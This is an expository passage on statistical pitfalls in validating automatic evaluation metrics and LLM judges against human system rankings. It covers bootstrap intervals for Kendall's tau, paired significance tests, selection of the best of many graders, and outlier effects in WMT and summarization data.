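The values in the last row are small partly because a bootstrap of systems keeps the items fixed, so each system's average is the same in every resample, however noisy that average is. The middle row is more informative because it allows for both kinds of uncertainty. If the width of an interval is proportional to the standard deviation, a narrowing of 12 to 14% means that adding more than 11,000 articles per system reduced the variance by about a quarter, so most of the uncertainty about other systems remained.

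Some of the remaining uncertainty came from the human ratings. Two human rankings based on different random sets of 100 articles agreed with a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85. The human rankings also stabilized only slowly as the number of articles grew, especially on SummEval. Deutsch and colleagues thought that better training or a better procedure for annotators would probably be more feasible than paying for enough extra ratings.

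In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke each reference summary into short factual statements and asked annotators only whether a system's summary contained each one, which raised agreement between annotators. They also collected ratings for 500 documents in each of three test sets. When two systems differed by one or two points on a ROUGE score, the chance of detecting a significant difference in the human ratings was about 50% with 500 documents and about 20% with 100. The confidence intervals for the graders' system-level tau narrowed as the number of documents rose, but they were still wide.

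That collection had more items than SummEval and REALSumm but fewer systems, with twelve for one test set and eight for each of the others. With eight systems and an observed tau of 0.8, the Fisher-type formula gives an interval of 0.42 to 0.94. The formula does not include the number of documents, so rating more of them changes the interval only by changing the observed tau, which tends to rise as the averages become less noisy.

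Eight systems may also amount to fewer than eight independent observations. For XSum, a test set of short news summaries, Liu and colleagues had trouble finding enough systems with available outputs, so they included closely related ones. The eight included the summarization models BART and PEGASUS, a version of the CLIFF method built on each, and two variants of the BRIO system. If a metric overrates text written by BART, it will probably overrate systems built on BART too. Both the formula and the ordinary bootstrap treat related systems as independent draws, which makes the interval too narrow. One could resample whole families of systems instead, but that leaves even fewer units to draw from.

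### When the bootstrap has too few systems

Resampling systems is the right approach for a claim about other systems, but it works badly with only a handful of them. Kiriliouk and colleagues note that samples drawn with replacement very often contain ties, which is a problem for statistics based on ranks. Five draws from five systems include all five only 3.8% of the time (120 of 3,125 possible sequences), and include 3.4 different systems on average.

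When a resample includes the same system more than once, the effect on tau depends on the formula. If the formula divides by all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a system paired with its own copy counts as neither right nor wrong, which lowers tau. A grader that ranked five systems perfectly would then average 0.8 across the resamples instead of 1. The tie-adjusted tau excludes these pairs, which prevents the drop, but it is still computed from fewer distinct systems.

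The example with systems A to E is small enough to work out every possible resample. The grader's only mistake was to swap B and C, so any resample that lacks B, C or both has a tie-adjusted tau of 1.

| Tau in the resample | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.6% |
| 0.71 to 0.80 | 17.3% |
| 0.50 to 0.56 | 17.3% |
| 0.14 | 3.8% |
| 0 | 2.9% |
| −1 | 1.0% |
| undefined | 0.2% |

More than half of the resamples give a tau of 1, which would mean a perfect grader, although the observed tau was 0.8. A resample made up of only B and C gives −1, and tau is undefined for one that repeats a single system. The 95% interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, runs from 0 to 1. For the same data, the Fisher-type formula gave −0.19 to 0.98, and the formula with an estimated variance gave 0.27 to 1.33. These three standard methods disagree so much that the limits from any one of them deserve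 little weight.

A perfect ranking causes a worse failure. If the grader ranks all n systems in the same order as people do, every resample with at least two different systems has a tie-adjusted tau of 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. The estimated variance in the formula above is also zero. In the ratings that Liu and colleagues collected for SamSum, a test set of chat conversations, ROUGE-2 ranked the eight systems perfectly. Bootstrapping those systems would give an interval of zero width, but the same metric had a tau of 0.64 on the eight systems for XSum and 0.76 on the twelve for the third test set. Both values are far outside that interval, although the drop is not due only to the choice of systems, because the texts differed too.

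A more sensible lower limit is the expected tau of the worst grader that would still rank every system correctly in 5% of validations. Under the Mallows model, this limit is about 0.34 for five systems, which means getting a third of pairs wrong, and about 0.75 for eight. These limits are only as reliable as the model, but they do reflect how much weaker the evidence from a perfect ranking of five systems is than from a perfect ranking of eight.

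Simulations of other correlations confirm that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow in small samples. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) reports how often several kinds of nominal 95% interval contained a true correlation of 0.25 with ten observations. The percentile interval, the kind described above, did so 92% of the time. The "basic" interval, which mirrors the percentiles around the observed value, did so 78% of the time. (For systems A to E, it would run from 0.6 to 1.6.) A third kind reached 98.6%, but its average length was more than 2, the full distance from −1 to 1. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) calls the common view that the bootstrap suits small samples and classical formulas suit large ones "backward", because the percentile interval is too narrow when the sample is small.

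The error doesn't always go in that direction. In simulations comparing two predictors of the same outcome, *Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (2026) found that a bootstrap test based on Kendall's tau was too cautious in small samples and missed real differences. The test's apparent stability probably came from distortions that offset each other, so widening every bootstrap interval by a fixed amount would not correct the error.

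Kiriliouk and colleagues studied a smoothed bootstrap that avoids ties. It picks a system at random, looks up its rank r in one ranking and s in the other, and draws one new value from a beta distribution centred on r/(n + 1) and another from one centred on s/(n + 1). After repeating this n times, it ranks the new values and calculates tau. Two copies of the same system now get slightly different values, so the interval has some width even when the two rankings agree perfectly. But the smoothing also weakens the relationship. For Spearman's coefficient, the smoothed distribution has (n − 1)/(n + 1) times the observed value, which with five systems turns a perfect 1 into 0.67. In their simulations, the smoothed intervals for tau had coverage close to the nominal 95%, but the smallest sample had 40 observations, and most validations of graders have fewer systems than that.

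## Testing one grader against another and choosing the best of many

Researchers usually compare a new metric with an established one, or try several judge prompts and keep the one with the highest tau. A confidence interval for a single grader doesn't show whether one grader is really better than another, or how much luck raised the chosen prompt's tau.

### Why the comparison has to be paired

Suppose grader X has a tau of 0.8 and grader Y a tau of 0.6 on the same systems. Checking whether the intervals for the two taus overlap makes real differences too hard to find, because much of the graders' error is shared. Both are compared with the same human ratings of the same systems. If the raters were too generous to system C, both taus will be lower. If the sample includes two systems of nearly equal quality, both graders will have trouble ranking that pair.

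The variance of the difference between two correlations is

Var(r_X − r_Y) = Var(r_X) + Var(r_Y) − 2Cov(r_X, r_Y)

If two graders' correlations each have a standard error of 0.2 and their errors are unrelated, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.28, so a gap of 0.2 means little. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.13, and the same gap is about 1.6 standard errors. A paired test accounts for this shared error. When Deutsch and colleagues compared summarization metrics in 2021, nearly all the confidence intervals overlapped, but paired tests found significant differences.

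### Williams' test

The classical paired test for two correlations with a shared variable dates from 1959 and bears the name of the statistician E. J. Williams. It needs three Pearson correlations: r_X and r_Y, which relate each grader's averages to the human averages, and r_XY, which relates the two graders' averages to each other. With r̄ as the mean of r_X and r_Y, the test statistic is

t = (r_X − r_Y) · √[(n − 1)(1 + r_XY) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + r̄²(1 − r_XY)³)]

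K = 1 − r_X² − r_Y² − r_XY² + 2 r_X r_Y r_XY

One compares t with a t-distribution that has n − 3 degrees of freedom.

The p-value for the difference between two graders depends heavily on the third correlation, the one between the graders themselves. With ten systems, r_X = 0.9 and r_Y = 0.8, the one-sided p-value is 20% if that correlation is 0.6, 11% if it is 0.9, and 3.7% if it is 0.95. Graders that nearly always agree share most of their chance error, so chance is less likely to explain a gap between them.

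Williams' test treats each system as one observation, which suits a claim about other systems. But it assumes that the averages follow a joint normal distribution, and Deutsch and colleagues found that scores in their summarization data generally did not. The test also detects fewer differences when both correlations are modest. If the two correlations in the example fall to 0.65 and 0.55 while r_XY stays at 0.9, the p-value rises from 11% to 23%, although the gap is the same. On German-to-English data from a 2019 translation contest, where the metrics' correlations averaged 0.9, the test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, it found only 3.

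A significance test that misses many real differences between metrics produces many joint winners. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest for translation metrics, used to declare any metric a winner if no other significantly outperformed it. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) counts nine co-winners for Chinese-to-English in 2017. A metric may have been among the nine because there were too few systems to distinguish it from a better one.

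### Swapping the two graders' scores

A paired permutation test does without the normal distribution. If two graders were equally good and interchangeable, it would not matter which of them had produced a given score, so one can swap their scores at random and see how large a difference arises. Deutsch and colleagues adapted the idea to tables of systems and items:

1. Standardize each grader's scores, so that a metric on a scale of 0 to 1 and a judge on a scale of 0 to 100 become comparable.
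2. Calculate the observed difference between the two graders' correlations with the human ratings.
3. Go through the table and toss a coin for each unit. On heads, exchange the two graders' scores for that unit.
4. Average the rows of the two new tables and recalculate the difference in correlation.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one.

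(Their own pseudocode counts only strictly larger differences. With few systems, tau takes few values and exact ties are common, so it is safer to count them.)

The unit in the third step can be a system with all its items, an item with all its systems, or a single output. Swapping by system allows only 2ⁿ assignments for n systems, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 6.3% with four systems (1/16) and 3.1% with five (1/32).

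Deutsch and colleagues compared the power of the tests, meaning the chance that each detects a real difference, on two graders of which one was certainly worse. The better grader was ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that a summary shares with a reference summary. The worse one was ROUGE-1 applied to only a random k% of the summary's words. They scored the 16 systems of SummEval with both versions and counted how often each test found the full ROUGE-1 superior, over 1,000 trials for each setting. At system level, Williams' test and a paired bootstrap that resampled both systems and items had power close to zero for every k. The test that swapped single outputs had the highest power throughout, though its power fell as k approached 100% and the two versions became alike.

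They attribute the failure of Williams' test to ROUGE-1's system-level correlation of only about 0.6, and expect the test to do better in machine translation. For summarization, they recommend the test that swaps single outputs, and they expect its conclusions to hold for other systems as well as other items.

The arithmetic of the swaps does not support the part about other systems. Suppose grader X ranks systems A to E as people do, and grader Y gives every system the same average as X except C, which it overrates enough to put it above B. Their taus are 1 and 0.8. Now swap by system. Exchanging the scores of A, B, D or E changes nothing, and exchanging C's scores hands Y's mistake to X. (Standardizing would shift the scores slightly, which I ignore here.)

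Half of the 32 assignments therefore give X the advantage and half give it to Y, so the p-value is 50%. That is reasonable for a test of how the graders would compare on other systems, because the only evidence is one mistake about one system.

Swapping single outputs instead, with thousands of items per system, gives each new table about half of C's scores from X and half from Y. Both tables then give C nearly the same average, midway between its two original averages. Unless that midpoint is almost exactly B's score, both tables put C on the same side of B, so the difference in tau is zero and the p-value approaches zero. Swapping whole items has the same effect. In both cases, the random variation between the tables shrinks as the number of items grows, however few systems there are. A small p-value then rules out noise from the items as the cause of the gap, but not an unlucky choice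 of systems. Ruling out only noise from the items is easier, which probably explains some of the extra power in the simulation.

The simulation always made one grader worse, so it also cannot show how often a test finds a difference between graders that are equally good on other systems.

### How the translation contest ranks graders now

WMT has changed how it tests one metric against another several times, as Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. In 2013 the organizers resampled only the human judgments, because they could not resample the submitted metrics. They adopted Williams' test in 2016, and in 2021 they moved to pairwise accuracy and tested differences by swapping single outputs.

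Pairwise accuracy is a coarse measure when there are few systems. Fourteen systems make 91 pairs, so a grader can get only 92 different scores, and most graders score within a narrow part of that range. On English-to-German data from 2022, 21 metrics had only 11 distinct scores, and five of the metrics had the same score.

Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted in 2024. For each pair of systems i and j, it takes a p-value from the human ratings, p_h, and another from the grader's scores, p_m. Each is near 0 if the scores clearly favor i, near 1 if they clearly favor j, and near 0.5 if they barely separate the two. The grader's score is the average over all pairs of

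1 − |p_h − p_m|

If people clearly prefer i (p_h = 0.01) and the grader weakly prefers it too (p_m = 0.40), the grader scores 0.61 for the pair, where ordinary pairwise accuracy would give it 1. If people slightly prefer i (p_h = 0.45) and the grader slightly prefers the other (p_m = 0.55), the grader scores 0.90 instead of 0.

On the same English-to-German data, the soft version gave all 21 metrics different values and raised the number of significant differences from 108 to 163, out of 210 pairs. Those tests swapped whole items, so the gain came from less noise on a fixed set of systems. Thompson and colleagues also ran an experiment that is more relevant to other systems. They dropped systems at random and compared the resulting ranking of metrics with the ranking from the full set. The soft version's ranking was more stable for every language pair they tried, although the smaller sets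 were always drawn from the full set.

The organizers of the 2025 contest scored 48 graders, including general-purpose language models with a simple prompt, on around 20 translation systems per language pair. To compare each pair of graders, they swapped single outputs up to 1,000 times and used a 5% significance threshold. They checked the p-value after every 100 swaps and stopped early if it was below 0.02 or above 0.50 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

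They then sorted the graders into ranked groups. Starting from the highest score, they gave each grader rank 1 until they reached one that differed significantly from a grader already in the group. That grader started rank 2, and they continued in the same way down the list. This procedure can give two graders different ranks even when they do not differ significantly. Suppose P scores above Q and Q above R, and only P and R differ significantly. P and Q then share a rank, and R starts the next one.

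The number of groups also depends on the measure. Lavie and colleagues found 20 groups with soft pairwise accuracy and 10 with ordinary pairwise accuracy, though the scores hardly changed. Claude 4 scored 0.833 on the soft measure, which put it in the second group, and 0.839 on the ordinary one, which put it in the first. Because the tests swapped single outputs, the finer grouping is a more reliable guide to how the graders compared on that year's systems than to how they would compare on others.

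### The best of many graders

A paired test compares two graders chosen in advance. In practice, people often try many graders and report the best, and the highest of many taus is high partly by luck.

If one grader reaches some value with probability p, at least one of g independent graders reaches it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^g

A worthless grader reaches a tau of 0.8 on five systems with probability 5/120. With ten such graders, the chance that at least one reaches 0.8 is 1 − (115/120)¹⁰, or 35%. With 48 graders, the number in the 2025 contest, the chance is 87%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of systems, and for mediocre graders whose expected tau is about 0.5 under the Mallows model.

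| Systems | Best of 10 worthless graders reaches 0.8 | Best of 48 worthless | Best of 10 mediocre | Best of 48 mediocre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 5% | 23% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 38% | 90% |
| 15 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 10% | 39% |

Ten systems are enough to make a worthless winner unlikely, but a mediocre one remains a serious possibility even with fifteen.

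The winner's tau also overestimates its quality. If ten graders each have an expected tau of 0.5, the best of them on five systems ranks all five perfectly 67% of the time, and its tau averages 0.93. With ten systems, the average is 0.77. The winner's expected tau on new systems is still 0.5, because all ten graders are equally good.

Picking the grader with the highest tau still helps. If one good grader, with an expected tau of 0.8, is tested alongside nine mediocre ones and ties are broken at random, this method selects the good grader 30% of the time on five systems and 61% of the time on ten, compared with 10% for picking at random.

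These figures assume independent graders, but real graders overlap. If ten graders were exact copies, trying all of them would be the same as trying one, and the chance that the best mediocre grader reaches 0.8 on five systems would be 31% instead of 98%. If they formed three families, identical within each family and independent between them, the chance would be 68%. On ten systems, it would be 5% for ten copies, 13% for three families and 38% for ten independent graders. Ten prompts for the same model probably behave more like a few independent graders than like ten.

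In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) compared 72 metrics with human ratings of stories by ten systems, on six criteria such as coherence and surprise. They ranked the metrics by the absolute size of their correlations, which doubles the chance that a worthless metric will reach any given threshold. For a single criterion, 72 independent worthless metrics would have a 70% chance of producing at least one tau of 0.6 or more in either direction. But most of the metrics that compare a story with a human-written one had taus above 0.7 with one another, so the 72 metrics amounted to far fewer separate attempts. The top three metrics for each criterion did not differ significantly by Williams' test.

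Liu and colleagues compared 14 metrics on SamSum systems. ROUGE-2 and Lite³Pyramid both ranked the systems perfectly and five more metrics reversed only one pair, so the result gave little basis for choosing among them. On XSum, which had different systems and texts, Lite³Pyramid had a tau of 0.71, and the tau of QAEval, one of the five, fell from 0.93 to 0.43.

### Prompts, weights and panels

Most of the search for a grader happens before anyone lists the candidates. A team that tries four judge models, five prompts and three ways of combining repeated verdicts has 60 candidates, even if its paper describes only one. Choosing whatever raises tau on the validation systems favors candidates whose errors happen to cancel out on those systems. If a judge overrates system C for its long answers, a prompt that penalizes length will look like an improvement, whether or not length misleads the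 judge about other systems.

Combining judges does not avoid the problem, because choosing which judges to include and how to weight them is also a search. With only five systems, a weighted sum of ten judges has enough adjustable weights that it can generally reproduce the five human averages exactly, even if the judges' scores are pure noise.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built a more careful version of such a panel. For each output, their method picks a jury from a pool of ten AI judges, using models that predict which judges will agree with a human expert. A judge counts as agreeing if its score falls within a set tolerance of the expert's. The researchers searched over jury sizes from two to nine and a separate tolerance for each judge, and kept the combination with the highest Kendall's tau on a validation set. Even two possible tolerances per judge would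 give 8 × 2¹⁰, or 8,192, combinations. The researchers also used validation tau to choose the members of one of the simpler juries in their comparison and to set the weights of another.

The damage is limited because Li and colleagues' tau compares scores for individual outputs, which far outnumber systems, and because they measured the final results on a separate test set. The dynamic jury did better on that set than single judges and fixed juries. But they divided the data by output, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so summaries by the same system can fall in all three parts. The test set therefore guards against a jury that suits particular outputs by luck, but offers much less protection against one that suits particular systems.

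WMT (2026) kept teams from tuning their graders to the official human ratings by withholding those ratings during the contest. Each team could submit two versions of a grader by early August, and the human judgments were due around September. The public leaderboard compared entries with automatically derived scores, only to catch faulty files. A reader who later adopts the top grader is still choosing the best from the whole field.

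### Correcting for the number of attempts

Forty-eight graders make 1,128 pairs. If all of them were equally good and each comparison had a 5% false positive rate, about 56 pairs would still differ significantly. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent.

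Deutsch and colleagues applied it separately to each summarization metric's comparisons with all the others. At system level, QAEval and BERTScore (which compares texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words) did best on TAC 2008 and SummEval, with no statistically significant difference between the two. No other metric consistently beat every version of ROUGE. On REALSumm the ROUGE metrics did well, so the choice of data affected which metric looked best even after formal testing.

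Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power, which is already low in small validations. Liu and colleagues analyzed about 200 pairs of metrics and found that significant differences were already hard to detect when two metrics performed similarly. When ten graders are tested on five systems, a Bonferroni correction lowers the one-sided significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%. Even a grader that ranks the five systems perfectly has a p-value of 0.83%, so no grader can pass.

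A grader can pass with ten systems, but the required tau rises with the number of attempts. The last column below is for a good grader, whose expected tau is 0.8 under the Mallows model.

| Graders tried on ten systems | Threshold for each | Tau required | Chance that a good grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.467 | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.644 | 93% |
| 48 | 0.10% | 0.778 | 69% |

Holm's method, a common refinement, tests the smallest p-value at the Bonferroni threshold and relaxes the threshold for each larger one. It finds more differences overall but makes it no easier for the best grader to pass.

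Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when graders resemble one another. A permutation test can account for the resemblance. It keeps every grader's averages in place, shuffles the human averages among the systems, recalculates all the taus and records only the highest. After many shuffles, one compares the highest observed tau with the recorded values. A perfect ranking of five systems would keep its single-grader p-value of 0.83% if ten graders were identical, but the p-value would rise to about 8% if they were independent.

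All these corrections limit the chance that a worthless grader passes, but they don't do the same for mediocre graders. On ten systems, a mediocre grader has a 29% chance of reaching the corrected threshold of 0.644, so if someone tries ten independent mediocre graders, at least one passes 97% of the time. The corrections also leave the winner's tau inflated. An unbiased estimate requires choosing the grader first and then measuring its tau on held-out systems that were not used to choose it.

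## How outliers and the range of systems change the correlation

Measuring a grader on held-out systems removes the effect of lucky selection, but the correlation still depends on how much those systems differ in quality. Almost any grader can tell a broken system from a working one, so including a broken system, or a wide range of good and bad ones, raises the correlation even though the grader is no better at separating similar systems.

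### What one bad system does

Suppose five systems are close in quality and a sixth, L, is much worse.

| System | Human average | Grader average |
|---|---|---|
| F | 74 | 7.4 |
| G | 73 | 7.1 |
| H | 72 | 7.3 |
| J | 71 | 7.5 |
| K | 70 | 7.2 |
| L | 60 | 6.1 |

Among the first five systems, the grader ranks five of the ten pairs as people do and reverses the other five, so Kendall's tau is 0. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are also 0. Adding L raises Pearson's coefficient to 0.92.

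With L included, the means are 70 and 7.1. L is 10 points below the first mean and 1 point below the second, so it contributes 10 to the numerator of Pearson's formula, while the other five systems together contribute 2. The denominator is √(130 × 1.3) = 13, so the correlation is 12/13, or about 0.92. If L had scored 30 and 3.1, the correlation would have been 0.99.

Tau rises less because it ignores distance. L adds five pairs, all in the right order, which makes 10 of 15 and a tau of 0.33, however bad L is. (Spearman's coefficient becomes 0.43.) In general, if a grader has a tau of t on all the systems but one, and correctly puts that one last, its tau on all n systems is

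tau = ((n − 2)t + 2) / n

With 22 systems, a single outlier can lift a tau of 0 only to 0.09.

The outlier also makes the standard significance test for Pearson's coefficient misleading. For the six systems, that test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.4%, while a permutation test gives 8.8%. One in six shuffles returns the grader's lowest score to L, and just over half of those shuffles produce a correlation at least as high as the observed one.

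### Outliers in a translation contest

For years WMT ranked translation metrics by Pearson's correlation coefficient. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalyzed WMT's 2019 data to see how much the results depended on outlier systems. The data covered 18 language pairs, typically with 10 to 15 systems each. Annotators rated translations on a slider from 0 to 100, usually giving 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system where enough annotators were available.

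Mathur and colleagues identified outliers from the human scores alone:

1. Find the median of the systems' human scores.
2. Take each system's distance from that median, find the median of these distances, and multiply it by 1.483. The result is the median absolute deviation (MAD), and the factor makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed.
3. Divide each system's distance from the median score by the MAD.
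4. Discard the system if the result is above 2.5, whether the system is better or worse than the rest.

For systems F to L, the median is 71.5 and the MAD is 2.2. L is 5.2 MADs below the median, so the rule discards it. The more familiar approach of counting standard deviations from the mean would keep L, because L lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation enough to be only 1.96 standard deviations away. In a set of n values, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, so with eight or fewer systems, that approach can never flag an outlier at a cutoff of 2.5.

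Using only the human scores to identify outliers keeps the metric's mistakes visible. A system with an ordinary human score and a strange metric score is evidence that the metric made a mistake, and discarding the system would hide it.

Twelve of the 18 language pairs contained at least one outlier. The table gives Pearson correlations for some of these pairs. ESIM is a neural network trained on human ratings, and YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text instead of with a human translation.

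| Language pair | Systems, with and without outliers | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22, 20 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | 22, 20 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | 22, 20 | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–Kazakh | 11, 9 | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Kazakh | 11, 9 | ESIM | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| English–Russian | 12, 11 | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
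| Gujarati–English | 11, 10 | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11, 10 | BLEU | 0.96 | 0.97 |

On English–German, YiSi-2's scores had no relation to the human scores for 20 of the 22 systems. Its correlation of 0.92 came from the other two, which were outliers. Kendall's tau would have been much lower. A metric that ordered the 20 systems at random and put the two outliers last, in the right order, would have an average tau of about 0.18.

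For English–Russian, by contrast, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one bad system, which turned a weak positive correlation into a strongly negative one of −0.77. The contest's official results listed absolute values, so they showed this correlation as 0.77.

Outliers also hide differences between metrics. With all the English–German systems included, BLEU's correlation is 0.97, almost as high as ESIM's 0.99. Without the two outliers, BLEU's falls to 0.81 and ESIM's to 0.93. Removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation in ten of the twelve language pairs, in one case to 0.58, while ESIM's never fell below 0.83.

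Always deleting outliers is risky because it can hide a metric's errors. For Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the outlier system too highly, so removing it raised their correlations. BLEU's rose from 0.83 to 0.97. The higher figure describes the remaining ten systems well but leaves out a serious error on the eleventh. Mathur and colleagues say that reporting only the correlation without outliers is "not ideal", but their final recommendation is to remove outliers before calculating Pearson's coefficient. Reporting both figures would avoid this conflict.

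One experiment tested how much a single system mattered by repeatedly drawing ten of the 22 English–German systems at random. Whenever the draw included the worst outlier, all the metrics had correlations above 0.97. When it included neither outlier, the correlations varied much more from draw to draw, and ESIM and a related metric, YiSi-1, usually did much better than BLEU. A team that validated on ten of these systems chosen at random would have had a 45% chance of including the worst outlier, which would have made every metric look excellent.

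The rule can work poorly when more than half the systems are nearly equal, because the MAD is then tiny and even moderately different systems count as outliers. On French–German, it discarded three of the ten systems.

An outlier can also be unusually good. When Chhun and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of stories, they followed Mathur and colleagues' advice and left out the stories written by people, which averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.73 for the best system. Many of the metrics score a story by its similarity to the human-written one, so they give the human-written story a perfect score. Including it would have added a point at the top of both scales. But the weakest of the ten remaining systems, HINT, averaged 1.86, which is 4 MADs below the median of the systems' average ratings, so the MAD rule would discard it too. Chhun and colleagues kept it,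 which may have raised their correlations.

### Widely spaced systems

Tau is higher when systems are further apart in quality, even if none is an outlier. Suppose a grader's average for each system equals the human average plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points on a 100-point scale. If two systems' human averages differ by d points, the grader orders them correctly with probability Φ(d/(3√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected tau for ten evenly spaced systems can be calculated from the average of this probability over all 45 pairs.

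| Gap between neighboring systems | Distance from best to worst | Chance of ordering two neighbors correctly | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4.5 points | 55% | 0.32 |
| 1 point | 9 points | 59% | 0.55 |
| 2 points | 18 points | 68% | 0.78 |
| 4 points | 36 points | 83% | 0.92 |

The grader is equally accurate in every row. A developer who validates it on systems 4 points apart will see a tau of 0.92. If the developer then uses it to choose between two versions half a point apart, the choice will be only slightly better than a coin toss.

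In a 2024 contest for search systems at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of information retrieval, an AI judge called UMBRELA rated how relevant the retrieved passages were. Its ranking of 75 systems had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from human assessors, but agreement was weaker among the top systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated tau for the systems that the assessors had ranked highest. It was about 0.85 for the top 60, 0.51 for the top 20 and 0.56 for the top 15. The system that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth in the human ranking, and the system that the assessors ranked first was sixth in UMBRELA's.

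The overall tau barely reflects how well the judge orders the top systems, because few pairs compare two of them. Seventy-five systems make 2,775 pairs, and only 190 of those are between systems in the top 20. If the judge had ordered the top 20 at random, its overall tau would still have been about 0.85. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also cautions that adding systems of varied quality can inflate the correlation of an AI judge that struggles to separate the leading ones. Some of the disagreement at the top may be noise, though, since the assessors judged only 27 queries and, as Clarke and Dietz note, the published results had no error bars.

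In 2022, Deutsch and colleagues tested summarization metrics on the kinds of comparisons researchers make in practice. In the recent papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement on a standard collection of news articles was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. The systems in the usual validation sets are much further apart. In REALSumm, they form low, middle and high groups about 5 ROUGE points apart. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recalculated tau using only pairs of systems that the metric scored within 0.5 points of each other. ROUGE-1's tau fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on SummEval and from 0.73 to 0 on REALSumm. BERTScore's tau fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the 20% of SummEval pairs that it scored most closely.

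These estimates rest on few pairs. SummEval's 16 systems make 120 pairs, and a fifth of that is 24. A tau of 0.08 on 24 pairs means about 13 are ordered correctly and 11 incorrectly, and a tau of 0.42 means about 17 are ordered correctly and 7 incorrectly. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that the human ratings may also be too noisy to order such similar systems. They call the correlations their best estimates but not definitive, and suggest that future studies collect human comparisons specifically between similar systems.

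To study close comparisons in translation, Mathur and colleagues checked 1,362 pairs of systems for statistically significant differences. When BLEU showed no significant difference, human judgments still significantly favored one system in half the pairs. When the BLEU difference was significant but under 3 points, more than half the pairs showed no significant difference in human judgments. The same was true of about a quarter of the pairs that differed by 3 to 5 BLEU points. They say most published improvements are 1 or 2 points.

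Newer metrics made fewer of these errors, but their errors were not independent. All four of the other metrics in the comparison shared more than half of any metric's wrong decisions. Agreement between two metrics is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

### The dispute over strong systems

For each of 18 language pairs, the 2019 WMT organizers sorted the systems by human score and recalculated every metric's correlation for the top N, from all the systems down to the best four. In 7 of the pairs, the correlations moved towards zero or below it as N fell. One possible explanation was that the metrics had stopped working on high-quality translations.

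Mathur and colleagues doubted this explanation. If quality were the cause, the correlations should fall most clearly in the four language pairs whose best systems came close to human translators. They fell in German–English and English–German, but stayed level in English–Russian and rose in English–Chinese. They also fell in English–Kazakh, whose best systems were far below human quality.

A smaller N also makes the correlation less stable, so the top-N method mixes the effect of the systems' quality with the effect of their number. To separate the two, Mathur and colleagues kept the number fixed and moved a window of four or eight systems up the human ranking, from worst to best. The correlation fluctuated, especially with four systems, and showed no consistent trend, whereas it should have declined as the window rose if metrics were failing on strong systems.

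On German–English, both BLEU and chrF (which compares sequences of characters) correlated perfectly with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth. For the top four, the correlation was −1. The two groups share the systems ranked second, third and fourth. Three points can lie on both a rising and a falling line only if they almost coincide, so the remaining system in each group, ranked fifth in one and first in the other, must have determined the result, which is the outlier effect on a smaller scale.

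Pearson's coefficient is nearly useless on four systems, even without an outlier. When two sets of normally distributed scores are unrelated, the coefficient on four systems is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. A worthless metric therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of a correlation above 0.9. On English–German, YiSi-2 had a perfect correlation in some windows of four systems, although it was worthless once the outliers were removed.

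The same arithmetic may explain a pattern in the story ratings. Chhun and colleagues dropped the worst systems one at a time, from ten down to four, and found that for most of their criteria the metrics' correlations first fell and then rose. They attributed the rise to the remaining systems being few and similar in quality. But they plotted absolute values, and for unrelated normal scores the average absolute correlation is 0.27 with ten systems and 0.50 with four, so chance alone would produce some rise. Dropping HINT, the outlier at the bottom, would be expected to cause the initial fall.

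Mathur and colleagues argued that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether metrics work well on strong systems, and that any small group of similar systems would give low and erratic correlations.

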